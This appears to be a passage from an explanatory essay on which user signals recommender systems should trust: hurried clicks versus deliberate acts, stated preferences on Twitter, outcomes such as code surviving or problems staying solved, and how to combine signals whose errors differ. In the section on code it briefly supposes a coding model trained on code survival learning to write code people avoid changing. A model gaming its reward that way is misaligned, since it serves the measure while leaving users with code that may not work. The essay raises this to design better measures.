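People have to decide to search for something, save it, follow its maker or pay for it. YouTube's help page lists searches and subscriptions among its signals, along with clicks on "not interested". Searches are especially useful because people say what they want before the recommender has shown them anything. A search for "how to bleed a radiator" is good evidence of a need, but it doesn't show whether the video the person then chose met that need.

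How much thought went into an act also affects what a system learns from it. Recommenders predict clicks in the hope of identifying preferences, but, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out, people can click mindlessly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested what happens to an algorithm trained on hurried choices. They model the chance that someone chooses an item as

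1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here u is how much she would like the item, g is 1 if the recommendation comes from someone outside her social group and 0 otherwise, and b is her bias, which grows when she decides quickly. If u = 1 for a film, she chooses it 73% of the time when someone from her group recommends it. When an outsider recommends it, she chooses it 71% of the time with a small bias of 0.1 and 65% of the time with a bias of 0.4. An algorithm that uses only her choices will estimate a lower u for the film when the recommendation comes from an outsider.

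In the experiment, 981 people picked four films from recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly attached names suggesting different races and genders to real reviews. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty, while others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender appeared to share their race and gender, and those with five minutes were 3.1 points more likely.

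Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed ones. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher than the others, and the one trained on rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the choices showed no statistically significant bias at either speed. The algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 1.9 places when trained on unhurried choices and 3.3 when trained on rushed ones.

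The researchers looked for the same pattern on Facebook. Users said they thought less when scrolling through posts in the News Feed than when choosing friends from the "People You May Know" list. In an audit of 662 American users' feeds, posts from friends of another race ranked lower than posts from friends of the user's own race, even when the user had said she wanted to see the posts equally. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same difference between the two systems in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the audit supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The laboratory experiment is a cleaner test because its two conditions differed only in time pressure.

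Rushed people are still somewhat attentive, so these experiments don't measure what happens when nobody is there. But they suggest giving more weight to actions that people think about before taking. This fits the practitioners' view that bookmarks and follows are worth more than likes.

Unfortunately, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, no more than a few percent of users on most platforms use the controls over what they see, apart from following accounts. Defaults also matter a great deal. The review cites an internal Meta document in which 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% kept the numbers hidden when that was the default. A company that read these settings as preferences would reach very different conclusions about how many people dislike like counts, depending on the default.

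Deliberate acts also become weaker evidence of what people value as time passes. Following a channel takes one decision, and the follow stays in place until the person removes it. YouTube's Beaupré has said that subscribers skip 90% of the uploads in their feed, according to PPC Land. Automatically renewing payments have the same problem, so the first payment is much better evidence than the twelfth. Price also affects who pays, and a student who can't afford a course may value it more than a manager whose employer buys it.

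Deliberate acts can also be strategic. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who quickly skips videos she normally enjoys, hoping the app will show her something different. A recommender could wrongly register this as a change in her taste. Other users try to influence what strangers see, for example by reporting posts they disagree with. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's reports can count.

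Rare clicks can still be useful if a model learns to predict them. Facebook users press negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company added predictions of dislikes, based partly on people dismissing posts, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A feed based on people's stated wishes might differ greatly from one that maximises engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then read the posts in random order and said whether she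 wanted to see posts like them.

Users liked the ranked posts only slightly better than those in the plain chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers. They liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked posts also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so ranking increased time spent but lowered stated preference for the political posts, even though users were presumably awake and reading.

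The researchers next scored the roughly 20 posts for each person, giving a post 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. The ten highest-scoring posts formed a new feed, which contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side.

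Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced racial and religious favouritism on Facebook. Political favouritism may differ because many people don't endorse their snap judgements about race but do, on reflection, prefer to hear from their own political side. If so, asking people to think harder will remove only the biases they disapprove of. Milli and colleagues chose from only 20 posts per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from political opponents that users would welcome.

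Abandoning predicted engagement has drawbacks too. When researchers gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook. Platforms at the 2024 workshop said their long-running tests of such feeds also showed lower retention. Adding other signals to engagement is more promising. Five of the seven platforms there were already predicting how users would answer questions about individual posts, but the review knew of no clear public evidence that this improved retention. The later tests at Meta and Kuaishou provide some evidence, although the reported gains are small. Kuaishou's retention measure rose by about 0.04%.

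### Checking what happened afterwards

The best evidence is often whether the product helped the user do what she came to do. Measuring this doesn't require her attention during the session, and flattering her won't change it. The outcome has to be closely tied to her purpose, however, because very broad outcomes barely change. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. Ranking changes usually shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000.

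For code, the outcome could be survival for a week, which is easy to measure because version-control software records every change to a file. Survival means more if the code has run. Suppose a fifth of newly accepted functions are faulty, and programmers find and replace 90% of the faulty ones that run.

| After a week | 100 functions that ran | 100 functions that never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Still in place | 82 | 100 |
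| Still in place and faulty | 2 | 20 |
| Faulty share of the survivors | 2% | 20% |

A function's survival in a codebase is good evidence that it works if it has been run, and no evidence if it hasn't. A coding tool should therefore count a surviving function as a success only if it has also run, ideally under tests that the coding model didn't write. A model trained on survival alone might learn to write code that people are reluctant to change.

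When somebody asks a chatbot why her printer keeps disconnecting, the outcome is whether the problem stays solved. Similarly, customer-service departments commonly track whether a customer contacts them again about the same fault. But the absence of a second contact is a default-yes signal. The user may have fixed the printer, bought a new one or asked somebody else. Asking a random sample of users a short question three days later would be enough to distinguish these cases.

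For a sleep recording, the outcome to measure is how soon the listener fell asleep and how well she slept. Watches and some earphones can estimate when someone falls asleep, but a music service needs the listener's permission to use that information. It also needs a fair comparison. If people fall asleep after 20 minutes with one recording and 30 with another, the first may attract people who are more tired. The service could randomly assign willing listeners one of two recordings each night, then compare each person's nights with one recording to the same person's nights with the other. It would also have to ask listeners in the morning how they slept, because the recording that works faster might also wake them at 4 am.

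Companies use some of these signals much more than others. YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou all describe ranking systems trained on survey answers, and return visits are a standard measure in A/B tests. None of the three describes a ranking system trained on outcomes such as whether viewers slept better or fixed a radiator. Those outcomes differ from one video to the next, and they usually happen where the service can't record them. Outcomes are easiest to measure for code, because a computer can check the resulting file.

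### Combining signals whose errors differ

| Signal | Does it take attention? | Value it captures | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey during the session | Yes, to answer with care | Interest or satisfaction at that moment | Sleepers are missing, and wording changes the answers |
| Question about returning | Yes | Expected future use | Habit looks like value |
| Survey the next day | Only when answering | Considered judgement, including regret | People who left are missing, and memory fades |
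| Search | Yes | A need the person has stated | It can't show whether the result helped |
| Save or follow | Yes, once | Expected later use | Few people do it, and old follows linger |
| First payment | Yes | Worth more than the price | Income affects who pays |
| Code that survives and runs | No | Code that works | Weak tests let faults through |
| Problem that stays solved | No | Practical help | People who gave up look satisfied |
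| Falling asleep sooner | No | Rest | Sensors make mistakes, and tired people choose differently |

No row is good enough alone, but a service can do better by combining several. Suppose it averages k signals whose errors are equally large. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then

remaining error variance = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

as a share of the variance of one signal. Four signals with unrelated errors leave 25% of the variance. Four with a correlation of 0.8 leave 85%, so the last three add very little. Measures calculated from the same playback log belong to the second case. Minutes, a morning survey and a search are much closer to the first.

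Averaging can't remove an error that every signal shares, but when signals disagree, the disagreement can help show why. A sleep recording might have long plays, hardly any survey answers during the session and good answers the next morning. A late-night binge might also have long plays, but with high ratings at the time and regret the next morning. A repair video could have only three minutes of watch time, a save and no further searches for the same fault. Ranking by watch time would put the repair video last, although it may have helped its viewer the most.

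Combining signals also makes manipulation harder. A producer can buy followers or make a six-hour video for people to sleep through, but neither will improve the answers randomly chosen viewers give when surveyed the next day.

Survey answers are scarce, so a service should ask more often where its other signals conflict. With 1,000 questions, it might ask 700 about videos with long plays but few saves or searches, and spread the other 300 at random over everything else. It would then weight each answer by the inverse of the probability of asking for it, so that the conflicting cases don't dominate the overall estimate. Most answers to the 300 random questions will match the other signals, but those questions are worth asking because only they can reveal a video on which the other signals are all wrong.
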